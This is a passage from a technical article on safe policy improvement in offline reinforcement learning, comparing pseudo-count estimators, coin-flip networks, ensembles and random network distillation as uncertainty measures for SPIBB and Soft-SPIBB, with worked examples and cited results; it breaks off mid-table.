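$$N = p\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

With a fixed step size of $\alpha = 0.01$, a state that makes up 3 per cent of the data has a pseudo-count of about 3 after a hundred observations and still about 3 after a million. For pseudo-counts to grow with real counts, the step size has to shrink in proportion to $1/n$, as it does in a tally.

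Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on *Freeway*, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their agent waited at the bottom for 250,000 frames, moved up for 250,000, and then repeated both phases. The CTS density model predicts the pixels of a small greyscale frame. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero the first time, and it grew roughly in line with real visits. By the end, the agent had been at the start position about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers, and the ratio between the two pseudo-counts also differed from the ratio between the real counts.

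During the second waiting phase, the pseudo-count for the top position rose slightly even though the chicken never reached it, because frames of both positions show the same road and cars. This error does little harm to an exploring agent. Under SPIBB, however, a long enough recording of one situation could raise the pseudo-count of a different one above the threshold.

### What a fixed dataset changes

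An exploring agent needs a count only for the state it has just reached, and the model would make the update that produces $p'$ anyway. SPIBB-DQN also needs counts for state-action pairs in which nobody took the action. For each such pair, the algorithm must compute $p$, make a trial update, compute $p'$ and restore the old weights. This takes up to 90,000 trial updates for 10,000 helicopter transitions, plus nine for every decision after deployment. The CTS model can return the change in probability without a real update, but a neural model cannot.

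The theory also assumes that the model trains on each state exactly once, in the order in which the states occurred. Neural networks usually do better with random batches and many passes. Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, worked through this conflict with PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel from the ones before it. They trained on every frame once, at a constant learning rate, and then corrected the result by hand. With $g = \log p' - \log p$, which they call the prediction gain, their pseudo-count is

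$$\tilde N = \left(\exp\left(c\, n^{-1/2} \max(0, g)\right) - 1\right)^{-1}, \qquad c = 0.1$$

The network learned about as well from shuffled frames as from frames in sequence, so a single shuffled pass over an offline dataset should be feasible. With the new counts, the agent reached a higher top score than the CTS version in 52 of 57 Atari games.

Ostrovski and colleagues found that, in exploration, $c$ could vary by a factor of 10 to 100 without much effect on the agent. Offline, a poor choice of $c$ is dangerous if a fixed threshold is applied to the pseudo-count. When the exponent is small, the pseudo-count is inversely proportional to $c$, so a tenfold decrease in $c$ turns a count of 2 into about 20, and a threshold between those values would classify the pair differently.

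The formula also sets the gain to zero when a training step lowers the probability of the state it trained on, which sometimes happens. The pseudo-count then becomes infinite. An exploring agent misses a bonus as a result, while SPIBB-DQN would treat an unknown action as perfectly well known because of an optimisation error.

An exploring agent can miss some novel states and still do well, but a single overcounted action can ruin an offline policy. Simão and colleagues judged the density-model counter and other exploration methods "not robust enough" for pessimistic methods, which must identify every uncertain state-action pair. They call the lack of a suitable estimator the main limitation of SPIBB methods, though they report no experiment on this point.

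Most exploration counters also count only states. There are three obvious ways to extend them to state-action pairs. The first is to give a single model both the state and the action, but the action may have little effect on its output, since it is one number beside thousands of pixels. The second is to train a separate model for each action, which avoids that problem but leaves less data for each model. The third is to multiply the state's count by the baseline's probability of taking the action. This takes little compute and needs no second model, but it gives the expected count rather than the actual one. An action with a baseline probability of 2 per cent has an expected count of 1 after 50 visits to the state, but in about 36 per cent of such datasets it is never taken there.

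### Hash codes

Hashing is the simplest alternative. A hash function maps each state to a short code, and a table stores how often each code-action pair occurs. The table can be filled in one pass over the data, in any order, and lookup time does not depend on the dataset's size. The counts are integers that tally actual observations.

Hash-based counting assumes that all states with the same code are interchangeable. Dividing the helicopter's variables into intervals is one such hash, but two almost identical states on either side of a boundary then share no counts. For images, the code can record which side of several random planes the state lies on, so that similar images tend to get the same code. A trained network can also produce the code. Even simple hash functions have worked well in exploration, provided the code is neither too coarse nor too fine and keeps the information that matters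 for the task. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* classes hashing among the workarounds that depend heavily on domain knowledge.

### E-values

Choshen, Fox and Loewenstein (2018), in *DORA The Explorer*, count with the machinery of Q-learning itself. They imagine a copy of the environment in which every reward is zero, so the true value of every pair is also zero. The learner starts with an estimate of $E(s,a) = 1$ for every pair and updates it after each visit, with a learning rate $\alpha$ and a discount factor $\gamma_E$:

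$$E(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,E(s,a) + \alpha\,\gamma_E\,E(s',a')$$

$E$ starts at 1, and its remaining value measures how much there is still to learn. If $\gamma_E = 0$, each visit multiplies $E$ by $1-\alpha$, so after $n$ visits $E = (1-\alpha)^n$, and the logarithm of $E$ to the base $1-\alpha$ is $n$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, three visits reduce $E$ to $0.9^3 = 0.729$.

With a larger $\gamma_E$, the count of a state-action pair grows more slowly when the states after it are still unfamiliar. An action with many possible outcomes then needs more visits to reach the same count. This would suit a cautious offline method. E-values also have the advantage of counting pairs from the outset.

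On MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, Choshen and colleagues compared E-values from a linear model with a histogram of real visits and found strong positive correlations. But they summed the counts over the three actions, so the comparison does not test whether E-values distinguish well-tried actions from untried ones. On *Freeway*, they used a neural network and measured the agent's score. It converged in about 2 million steps, compared with about 10 million for the published density-model agent. Training with density-model counters also took ten times as long.

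E-values present two difficulties in offline training. They count updates, so ten passes over a dataset count each record ten times. The user can divide by the number of passes, but after the 2,000 passes of the helicopter experiments, the E-value of a pair recorded once would be $0.9^{2000}$, about $10^{-92}$, which a network cannot represent reliably. More seriously, every training target lowers $E$, and no data keep it high at pairs that never occur. A network that generalises from seen to unseen pairs will lower $E$ for both, so the unseen pairs will look visited.

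### Coin-flip regression

Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris introduced the coin-flip network, which turns counting into regression, in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. Each record gets a random label of $+1$ or $-1$, and a network learns to predict the label from the state. Because the labels are random, the best prediction for a state that occurs $n$ times is the average of its $n$ labels. The expected square of that average is $1/n$.

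For a state with three records, all three labels agree a quarter of the time, and the squared average is 1. Otherwise two labels agree and one differs, so the average is $\pm 1/3$ and its square is $1/9$. The expected square is $\tfrac14 \cdot 1 + \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac19 = \tfrac13$, and its inverse is 3, the number of records.

A single coin gives a very noisy estimate, so each record gets $d$ of them and the network has $d$ outputs (here $d$ is a number of coins, not a distance):

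$$\frac{1}{\tilde N(s)} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i(s)^2$$

With $d$ coins, the relative error of this inverse count is $\sqrt{2(n-1)/(nd)}$. For 20 coins and a true count of 3, the error is about 26 per cent, so a typical estimate of the count lies between 2.4 and 4. For large counts, an error of 10 per cent requires 200 coins. The user can choose $d$ to give the precision needed near the threshold.

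This counter suits a fixed dataset better than a density model does. The labels stay the same, the network can train in random batches for as many passes as necessary, and any architecture will work. To count state-action pairs, the network can take the action as an additional input. In image versions of a grid world and a taxi game, Lobel and colleagues recovered the true visit counts where other pseudo-count methods failed. For SPIBB, this result is more useful than a game score because it tests the accuracy of the counts directly.

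A network with enough capacity and training time memorises the label of every record. In a continuous problem, it then returns a count of 1 for each record, the same count that made SPIBB useless there. The pseudo-count comes entirely from the network's failure to separate similar states, so the network's size and training time take over the role of the width $w$.

The opposite risk is overestimating the counts of states unlike anything in the data. The network's output for these states tends to be close to 0, which the formula converts to a very large count. A deployed SPIBB agent would then trust its Q-values where it has no evidence. Lobel and colleagues correct this by adding the output of a second network with frozen random weights, scaled so that its average square is 1. Training cancels the added output on states in the data, and elsewhere the estimated count is about 1. Offline users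 need this correction and should test it on states chosen to be far from the dataset.

*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) applies a coin-flip network to language models, treating prompt-response pairs as state-action pairs, and dismisses density models as impractical in that setting. This supports the claim that coin-flip networks scale to very large spaces, but the paper uses the counts to reward rare responses during online training, so it does not test them as a safeguard.

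### Constraining the policy or penalising the value

An offline algorithm can use a pseudo-count to restrict the policy, as SPIBB-DQN does, or to lower the estimated value of rare actions, as RaMDP does. Simão and colleagues ran both on the helicopter with the same kind of pseudo-count, training each algorithm on 1,000 datasets of 3,000 transitions and 1,000 datasets of 10,000. Their baseline scored 2.27 on average. They set $N_\wedge$ to 1 and RaMDP's penalty $\kappa$ to 1.75 for the smaller datasets, and $N_\wedge$ to 3 and $\kappa$ to 1 for the larger ones. Each cell gives the share of runs that beat the baseline's average, the mean score, and the score that 99 per cent of runs exceeded.

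| Algorithm | Use of the count | 3,000 transitions | 10,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB-DQN | constrains the policy | 92.8% / 2.85 / 1.90 | 99.2% / 3.34 / 2.39 |
| RaMDP | penalises the reward | 0.6% / 0.37 / −0.99 | 87.6% / 3.16 / 0.23 |
| Double DQN | none | 0.1% / −0.77 / −1.00 | 7.6% / 0.25 / −1.00 |

With 10,000 transitions, the two count-based methods have similar means, but the worst 1 per cent of policies score at most 0.23 for RaMDP and at most 2.39 for SPIBB-DQN. The comparison is not quite even because SPIBB-DQN uses the baseline's probabilities and RaMDP does not.

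Later count-based methods outside the SPIBB family mostly penalise the value of rarely seen state-action pairs. Count-MORL (Kim and Oh, 2023) learns a model of the environment from the data and uses it to generate artificial experience. It estimates the count of each state-action pair with hash codes and subtracts a penalty from the reward, with smaller penalties for higher counts. Grid-mapping pseudo-counts, a 2024 method built on the standard continuous-control algorithm soft actor-critic, divides continuous states and actions into cells and lowers the Q-values of pairs in sparsely filled cells. Both methods were designed for D4RL, a collection of simulated robot datasets. Neither needs a baseline policy, so they don't fall back on one when counts are low.

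### How pseudo-counts go wrong

Every estimator above can give a high count to a state-action pair that was never tried. With images, this happens when the similarity measure gives too much weight to the wrong pixels. In *Freeway*, the chicken's position largely determines what an action does, but the cars take up far more of the screen. A count based on pixel distance would therefore treat two frames with the same traffic as nearly identical even if the chicken is one lane further on in one of them. It would also treat frames with different traffic as unrelated when the chicken is in the same place.

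With low-dimensional states, the danger is that consequences can change sharply over a short distance. For example, the helicopter's motor melts above a velocity of 1. With the noise in that task, one step of forward thrust melts the motor 16 per cent of the time at a velocity of 0.85 and 84 per cent of the time at 0.95, though the two states are only 0.1 apart.

Suppose the data contain eight records of forward thrust at 0.85 and none nearer to the limit. The pseudo-count at 0.95 is then 4 under the narrow formula and 7.2 under the wide one, both above a threshold of 3. In a quarter of such datasets, none of the eight records shows a melted motor, so the Q-network has no examples from which to predict one at 0.95. SPIBB-DQN may then move all the probability it controls to forward thrust. A width of 0.1 would prevent this, but with four variables it would also reduce typical counts to a sixteenth.

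A side experiment by Simão and colleagues shows how much detail this pooling removes. They reconstructed the baseline from the pseudo-counts by dividing each action's count by the state's total. The reconstructed policy scored 1.22 with 3,000 transitions and 1.26 with 10,000, against 2.27 for the true baseline. A neural classifier trained on the same actions improved from 1.47 to 1.88. More data hardly helped the pseudo-count version, so most of its error must come from averaging over states in which the baseline behaves differently. With 3,000 transitions, using this reconstruction in SPIBB-DQN instead of the true baseline reduced the share of runs that beat the true baseline from 92.8 to 51.4 per cent.

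One weakness of density models is that they favour simple images. PixelCNN multiplies the probabilities of all the pixels, and the frames in these experiments have 42 × 42 = 1,764 of them. If the model gives each pixel of a crowded game screen an average probability of 0.95, the whole frame has a probability of about $10^{-39}$. A blank screen is easier to predict, and at 0.99 per pixel its probability is about $10^{-8}$, even if no blank screen occurred in training. Nalisnick and colleagues observed this effect in 2019, when models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers. The pseudo-count formula offers some protection because it depends on the change in probability after training on one more example. But if the model already predicts nearly every pixel, that change can be small and the count high, for instance when a failed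 camera sends the policy a black frame.

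## Estimating uncertainty with ensembles and random networks

An algorithm can also judge how well the data cover a situation without estimating a count. It trains an ensemble of several neural networks on the same data, each from different random initial weights, and compares their outputs. Training brings the outputs close together where data are plentiful, but where there are none, the outputs differ because each depends mainly on its network's initial weights. SPIBB can use this spread, called the ensemble's disagreement, as an uncertainty estimate $u(s,a)$, which should shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ as records accumulate.

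### Lack of data and noise in the environment

*Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) separates model (epistemic) uncertainty, which shrinks as the training data grow, from data (aleatoric) uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process itself and does not shrink. Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to fall back on the baseline.

Suppose one action gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability and has 10,000 records. The next reward is still unpredictable, but the estimated average has a standard error of only 0.05. Another action has two records, both with a reward of 6. Its recorded rewards don't vary, but two records are too few to estimate its average reliably. SPIBB should optimise over the first action and copy the baseline on the second, whereas a rule that bootstrapped wherever outcomes vary would do the opposite.

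An action still needs more records in a noisy task, and SPIBB handles this by letting the user raise the threshold.

Some estimators do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. One approach from exploration research trains a network to predict the next state and uses its prediction error as a sign of novelty. Most versions predict a single outcome, so the error stays high wherever transitions are random, as *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* points out. An estimator that ignores rewards and next states avoids this problem.

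### Five networks trained on noise

*Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2022) uses an estimator of this type in deep-SPIBB, a version of SPIBB that limits policy change according to uncertainty.

1. **Create five pairs of networks.** Each pair has a prior network $p_i$, whose random weights never change, and a trainable network $f_i$. Both take a state and return 64 numbers.
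2. **Draw a noise label for every record.** The label consists of 64 random numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a scale of 0.1.
3. **Train each $f_i$** to output the difference between the prior's output and the noise label.
4. **Compute the residual** $f_i(s) - p_i(s)$ for any state $s$ of interest.

If a state occurs $n$ times, it has $n$ different labels, and the output that fits them best is the prior's output minus the average label. The residual is then the negative of that average, which has a typical size of $0.1/\sqrt n$, so the residual shrinks at the rate SPIBB requires.

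The coin-flip network relies on the same fact. Lobel and colleagues prove that labels from any distribution with mean zero and variance one work, and that coin flips give the least noisy estimate.

As in the coin-flip network, the priors keep a state from looking familiar when it is unlike anything in the data. Training has not matched $f_i$ to $p_i$ in such states, so the residual is roughly the difference between two unrelated networks, which is usually large.

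To turn the residuals into one number, let $m_i(s)$ be the average of the 64 squared residuals of network $i$. The estimator combines the mean of the five values with their standard deviation:

$$u(s) = \sqrt{\bar m(s) + \alpha\, v(s)}, \qquad \bar m(s) = \frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5} m_i(s), \qquad v(s) = \sqrt{\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(m_i(s)-\bar m(s)\big)^2}$$

Brandfonbrener and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$. If the five values at a familiar state are 0.0020, 0.0025, 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.0030, their mean is 0.0025 and their standard deviation is about 0.0003, which gives $u(s) = 0.053$. The mean alone would give 0.05, the value expected after four visits. At an unfamiliar state, the values might be 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, which give $u(s) = 1.13$.

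The labels have to stay fixed during training. If the code draws new noise on every pass, each network averages over far more labels than there are records, and $u(s)$ shrinks with training time. As with coin flips, the estimate also depends on the network producing similar outputs for similar states instead of memorising every label.

The method adapts a technique from *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, by Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues. They prove that their estimates never fall below the uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm and converge to zero as data accumulate. The proof does not compare the estimates with the actual error of a Q-network. Brandfonbrener and colleagues acknowledge that their own neural estimates lack the guarantees available with exact counts.

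A deployed agent doesn't need the dataset, which is a practical advantage over distance-based pseudo-counts. It evaluates ten networks for each new state, regardless of the dataset's size. In the Atari experiments, the estimator trained for 100,000 steps, compared with a million for the Q-network.

### From states to state-action pairs

The five networks take only the state as input. To add the action, Brandfonbrener and colleagues train another network to predict the recorded action from the state. Its output $\beta(a|s)$ is a cloned behaviour policy, an estimate of how often the data-collecting policy takes each action. The uncertainty of a pair is then

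$$u(s,a) = \frac{u(s)}{\sqrt{\beta(a|s)}}$$

With exact counts, this reproduces the standard formula. If $u(s) = c/\sqrt{N(s)}$ for some constant $c$, and $\beta(a|s) = N(s,a)/N(s)$, then $N(s)$ cancels and $u(s,a) = c/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$.

The earlier example state has 20 records, and action 4 has a probability of 0.2. With $c = 1$, $u(s) = 1/\sqrt{20} = 0.224$. Dividing by $\sqrt{0.2} = 0.447$ gives 0.5, which equals $1/\sqrt{4}$ for the action's four records. The same calculation gives 0.71 for action 1, 0.35 for action 2 and 0.41 for action 3. A threshold of five records corresponds to an uncertainty of $1/\sqrt5 = 0.45$, so actions 1 and 4 are bootstrapped, as they were with counts.

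The match is exact because the clone's probability for each action equals that action's share of the state's records. A neural clone also learns from similar states, so it has the same weakness as multiplying a state's count by the baseline's probability. Both can make an action that never occurred in the state appear to have been recorded once or twice.

### The Seaquest ablation

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared three uncertainty estimates on *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game: the factored form above, an estimate from an ensemble that took the state and action together as input, and $1/\sqrt{\beta(a|s)}$, which leaves out the state part. They judged each by the game score of the resulting policy. The factored form did much better than the joint ensemble, but so did the estimate that used only the action probability.

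Predicting an action from an image is ordinary classification, and the dataset contains the correct answers. Estimating uncertainty over states and actions together is harder because, according to the paper, it implicitly requires modeling how often each combination occurs. This could explain why the joint ensemble did worst.

The success of the action probability alone is more awkward for deep-SPIBB. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that the state part either matters little in this game or is too inaccurate to add much. Without the state part, an action with a probability of 0.2 has the same uncertainty in a state with 5 records as in one with 5,000, although it has about one record in the first state and 1,000 in the second. The algorithm then limits changes only by the baseline's action probabilities, much as a support constraint does. SPIBB mainly improves on such constraints by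 accounting for the amount of data in each state, but this contributed little in the experiment. The ablation covers only one game, and its scores can't be used to determine which of the two explanations is right.

### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues introduced random network distillation (RND) for exploration in 2019. It resembles a single pair of deep-SPIBB's networks without the noise labels. One network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to reproduce its output on the recorded data. The squared difference between their outputs serves as the uncertainty estimate. Like the prior-network ensemble, RND does not use rewards or next states, so noise in the environment does not directly raise its estimate.

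Removing the noise labels simplifies the method but also removes the error's link to the count. With enough capacity and training, the second network can match the first exactly at every recorded state, so the error is zero whether a state occurs once or a hundred times. In practice, training stops earlier and the error falls gradually, at a rate that depends on the network and the learning rate. RND can therefore distinguish recorded states from very different ones, but it is less reliable at distinguishing a state recorded twice from one recorded eight times.

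*Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) applies RND to offline learning. The method trains the networks on the dataset's state-action pairs, freezes them, and uses their error as a value penalty in soft actor-critic, without an ensemble. It divides the error by its running standard deviation so that the penalty has a similar scale across tasks.

*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) reports that this algorithm scored 19.6, with a spread of 12.4 between runs, on a D4RL dataset that a random policy collected with a one-legged hopping robot. The paper's own variant scored 32.7 with a spread of 0.4. These scores show that an RND-type penalty can work well, but they do not measure how accurate its uncertainty estimates are.

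### Disagreement between Q-networks

An ensemble of Q-networks estimates uncertainty about the return instead of familiarity with the state. Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula for $K$ networks, where $\bar Q$ is the average of their values:

$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac1K \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(Q_k(s,a) - \bar Q(s,a)\big)^2}$$

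The result is in units of reward, so it has no direct translation into a number of records. Its meaning also depends on the training targets, as Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, show. With independent targets, each network learns from its own estimate of the next state's value. With shared targets, all networks learn from the same cautious estimate, such as the ensemble's mean minus its standard deviation:

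$$y_k^{\text{independent}} = r + \gamma\, Q_k(s',\pi(s')), \qquad y^{\text{shared}} = r + \gamma\,\big(\bar Q(s',\pi(s')) - u(s',\pi(s'))\big)$$

Suppose an action that appears often in the data earns no reward and leads to a state where the policy's next action has no data. Three networks estimate the value of that next action as 2, 4 and 6, so the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.63. With a discount factor of 0.9, the independent targets for the first action are 1.8, 3.6 and 5.4, which have a standard deviation of 1.47. The shared target subtracts one standard deviation from the mean before discounting, which gives 0.9 × (4 − 1.63) = 2.13 for all three networks, so their estimates for the first action no longer differ.

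Shared and independent targets give the same result here for a value penalty, because the mean minus the standard deviation of the independent targets is also 2.13. They give opposite results for a rule that bootstraps wherever disagreement is high. Independent targets add uncertainty about all later steps to the uncertainty about the current step, which is all that shared targets leave, so the rule could bootstrap an action with thousands of records. The original SPIBB rule depends only on the count of the state-action pair itself and applies the baseline again at the next state if data are scarce there.

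Shared targets can also turn a penalty into a bonus. When a network learns a higher value for one pair, its value for another may fall, so uncertainty at some next states can enter an estimate with a negative weight. For example, if two next states have standard deviations of 1 and 3 and weights of 1 and −0.5, shared targets apply the weights after computing the standard deviations. This gives a penalty of $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, which raises the value. Independent targets combine the weighted errors before computing the standard deviation, so the penalty can never be negative. In this example, it is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1.5^2} = 1.80$ if the errors are uncorrelated.

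Ghasemipour and colleagues derived this result for infinitely wide networks and then checked it with linear models on random datasets of 25 transitions. They ran 1,000 simulations and discarded those in which the values could diverge. In 221 of the remaining runs, shared targets produced a bonus for at least one state-action pair.

The choice also mattered on D4RL's antmaze tasks, in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze and earns a reward only at the goal. With ensembles of either 4 or 64 networks, independent targets beat the best earlier results and shared targets failed completely, although the two implementations differed by only two lines of code.

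### The cost of an ensemble

The best number of networks depends on the data. On the two antmaze datasets with the largest maze, Ghasemipour and colleagues scored 46.8 and 58.2 with 4 networks, and 72.6 and 71.4 with 64. On simpler locomotion tasks, where the data contain a narrower range of behaviour, 64 networks did no better than 4.

They also tested three ensemble designs from supervised learning whose members share most of their weights. A multi-head ensemble shares everything except the last layer, and MIMO (multi-input multi-output) shares everything except the first and last layers. A batch ensemble shares the large weight matrices but gives each member its own scaling factors. The table shows training speed relative to a single network.

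| Design | 4 members | 64 members |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Multi-head | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| MIMO | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Batch ensemble | 0.72 | 0.29 |

A 64-member multi-head ensemble trains eight times as fast as 64 separate networks. On antmaze, however, all three designs that use less compute than separate networks failed for most hyperparameter settings. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the weakness of multi-head ensembles to a lack of diversity, since members that share most of their weights tend to make the same errors.

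Their own design stores the members' common knowledge in one weight matrix and gives each member two vectors that modify it. In a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, the matrix has 65,536 weights and each member adds only 512. They report state-of-the-art D4RL results using close to the resources of one network. But they train every member toward the same target, which uses the lowest value among the members. Good benchmark scores also do not show that the members disagree where they should.

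RND may be able to replace an ensemble while using less compute. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, for infinitely wide networks, half of RND's average squared error has the same distribution as the variance of an ensemble. An RND network with 64 outputs corresponds to an ensemble of 65 networks. In a small numerical test, the difference between RND's halved error and the ensemble variance shrank as the networks became wider. The finite-width case, where networks also learn new features, remains open.

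The theorem applies to ensembles that fit fixed labels, so it doesn't cover ensembles of Q-networks whose independent targets propagate uncertainty back from later states. It also doesn't make RND's error a measure of how often a point was recorded, because in the infinite-width limit both that error and the ensemble's variance vanish at every recorded point, no matter how few times it appears in the data.

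Another way to save compute is to train the ensemble members for less time than the main model. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) used this approach for a world model, a network that predicts what follows each action. Its three members used about 21 per cent of the original training episodes and 5 per cent of the training steps. Their prediction errors on held-out data were 2.2 to 2.4 times those of the released model. The paper cautions that similar error patterns do not show that the members' uncertainty scales in the same way.

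### How well disagreement tracks real error

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested whether disagreement among five world models, trained from different random seeds, identifies bad predictions. The correlation between disagreement and actual error was 0.678 when the actions came from the task policy, but only 0.027 when they were random. A follow-up experiment varied the starting situation and the later actions separately, and disagreement became less informative as either moved away from the training data.

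These figures come from world models rather than Q-networks, so they do not transfer directly to SPIBB. The pattern is still worrying for any offline method, because disagreement was least informative where a safeguard matters most. A SPIBB policy stays fairly close to the baseline, which should keep many of its decisions in the region where disagreement is more informative, but a series of small changes can still lead it into unfamiliar states.

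A score that weighted disagreement and closeness to the training data equally ranked errors better overall than disagreement alone. The factored form in deep-SPIBB also combines two signals, but its second signal measures how common the action is rather than how familiar the whole situation is.

An ensemble can rank inputs correctly by uncertainty and still get the size of that uncertainty wrong. *UNIQ* (2026) treats ensemble disagreement as a reliable sign of unfamiliar data but notes that its size depends on the task. It therefore rescales the disagreement with conformal calibration, a family of methods that use errors on held-out examples to set error margins. Held-out examples from the same dataset can correct the scale for recorded behaviour, but they provide no evidence about actions absent from the dataset.

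Brandfonbrener and colleagues use a simpler correction, scaling the permitted policy change by the average uncertainty on a batch of training data. This makes settings comparable between tasks, but it also cancels part of the benefit of more data. If a dataset four times as large halves every uncertainty, the limit halves too, and the policy has no more freedom than before unless the user changes the setting.

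Ensembles also work less well on narrow datasets. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that ensemble disagreement alone could be insufficient when the data contained only expert behaviour, and they added a term that lowers the values of the policy's own actions relative to those of recorded actions. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that uncertainty can persist even in large datasets if the behaviour policy is biased, and that reliable estimates often require large ensembles.

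The results are more encouraging when an agent can correct its mistakes. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (Zhu, Hepburn et al., 2025) used disagreement between Q-networks to decide how strongly a robot should imitate recorded demonstrations. The success rate in a block-stacking task was 0.920, compared with 0.064 for an existing method. However, unlike an offline agent, the robot kept collecting experience and could discover that an estimate was wrong.

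### Testing an estimator against known counts

A user can test an estimator on a small problem with known counts before relying on it in a large one. Lobel and colleagues provide a model for this test. Their agent moved through a 42 × 42 grid, but the networks received each position as an 84 × 84 image. The inputs therefore posed some of the difficulty of a video game, while the experimenters could still count every visit. For offline use, the test needs a few changes:

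1. Collect a dataset with a policy that takes some actions often and others rarely, and record the true count of every state-action pair.
2. Train the estimator with the same architecture and settings as in the real task, and multiply its output by one constant to match the scale of $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$.
3. Plot $u(s,a)$ against $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$. A good estimator puts the points close to the diagonal.
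4. Find the pairs that have fewer than $N_\wedge$ records but an uncertainty below $1/\sqrt{N_\wedge}$. These are the dangerous errors, because SPIBB would change the policy there without enough data.
5. Check the pairs with no records separately. All of them should be above the cut-off.

After 100,000 steps in the grid, RND's estimates followed the general trend but were much more scattered than the coin-flip network's, and they fell too quickly at high counts. The PixelCNN density model gave the same value to states visited once and states visited 25 times, so no threshold could have separated them.

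For deep-SPIBB, it helps to plot $u(s)$ against $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$ and, separately, the cloned probabilities against the recorded shares of each action. If the first plot shows a poor fit and the second a good one, the state part is inaccurate, which is one of the two possible explanations for the Seaquest result.

A good result on a grid doesn't guarantee accuracy on the real task, but the user can partly check accuracy there without true counts by training the estimator once on the full dataset and once on a random quarter of it. The quarter has about a fourth as many records in each familiar region, so $u(s)$ should roughly double in those regions, before any rescaling by its average. If $u(s)$ hardly changes, the estimator measures only whether a state is familiar, not how much data there is about it.

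## Limiting policy change by an error budget: Soft-SPIBB-DQN and deep-SPIBB

A count threshold turns a continuous estimate into a yes-or-no decision, so a small error in the estimate can greatly change the policy. In the four-action example from the earlier sections, action 4 has four records and the threshold is 5, so SPIBB keeps the action's probability at the baseline value of 0.2. If the estimator returns 5 instead of 4, action 4 leaves the bootstrapped set, and because it has the highest Q-value, its probability rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Errors of this size are common in pseudo-counts.

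Soft-SPIBB, by Nadjahi and colleagues, replaces the threshold with an error budget. It may change the probability of almost any action, but each change uses some of the budget, and changes to uncertain actions use more. In the example, raising the estimate from 4 to 5 increases the probability of action 4 only from 0.39 to 0.41.

### The soft constraint

Let $u(s,a)$ be the uncertainty estimate for a state-action pair, for instance $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$. In every state, the new policy $\pi$ has to satisfy

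$$\sum_a u(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a|s) - \pi_b(a|s)\big| \le \epsilon$$

where $\pi_b$ is the baseline and $\epsilon$ is the error budget, which the user sets. At $\epsilon = 0$ the policy copies the baseline, and at $\epsilon = \infty$ it is greedy.

Moving probability from one action to another changes two terms of the sum, so each unit moved uses error budget equal to the sum of the two actions' uncertainties. If every action in a state has $N$ records, the policy can move a total probability of up to $\epsilon\sqrt N/2$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, it can move 0.2 with four records per action, 0.5 with 25 and all of the probability with 100. An action with a pseudo-count of zero has infinite uncertainty, so it keeps its baseline probability.

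If the error in each Q-value is at most $k$ times $u(s,a)$, the budget ensures that the policy's estimated gain over the baseline in any one state is wrong by at most $k\epsilon$. But each state has its own budget, so errors can accumulate over a long episode. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* disputes Nadjahi and colleagues' proof that the whole policy is safe.

The hard rule is a special case of this constraint. Setting $u$ to infinity for pairs below the threshold keeps their probabilities at the baseline. Setting it to $\epsilon/2$ for all other pairs lets their probabilities change freely, because the absolute changes in a state's probabilities sum to at most 2.

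Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), two widely used online algorithms, also keep a new policy close to an old one, but they allow the same amount of change regardless of how many records support it. Nadjahi and colleagues argue that neither would work well on a fixed dataset, because staying close to the baseline would be too conservative, and staying close to the algorithm's own latest policy would let it drift over successive updates to the same policy as Basic RL.

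### The greedy step

Finding the best policy within the budget is a linear program, which a standard solver can handle. Solving one for every state in every update is slow, so Nadjahi and colleagues also give an approximation:

1. Take the action with the lowest Q-value, $a^-$.
2. For every other action, divide the gain in Q-value by that action's uncertainty, and choose the action $a^+$ with the highest ratio:

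$$a^+ = \arg\max_a \frac{Q(s,a) - Q(s,a^-)}{u(s,a)}$$

3. Move probability from $a^-$ to $a^+$ until $a^-$ has none left or the budget runs out.
4. Repeat with the next-worst action, and stop when the budget is gone or only the best action remains.

The example state has Q-values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and baseline probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Its counts of 2, 8, 6 and 4 give uncertainties of 0.707, 0.354, 0.408 and 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the algorithm makes two moves:

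| Move | Cost per unit of probability | Probability moved | Budget used | Gain in estimated value |
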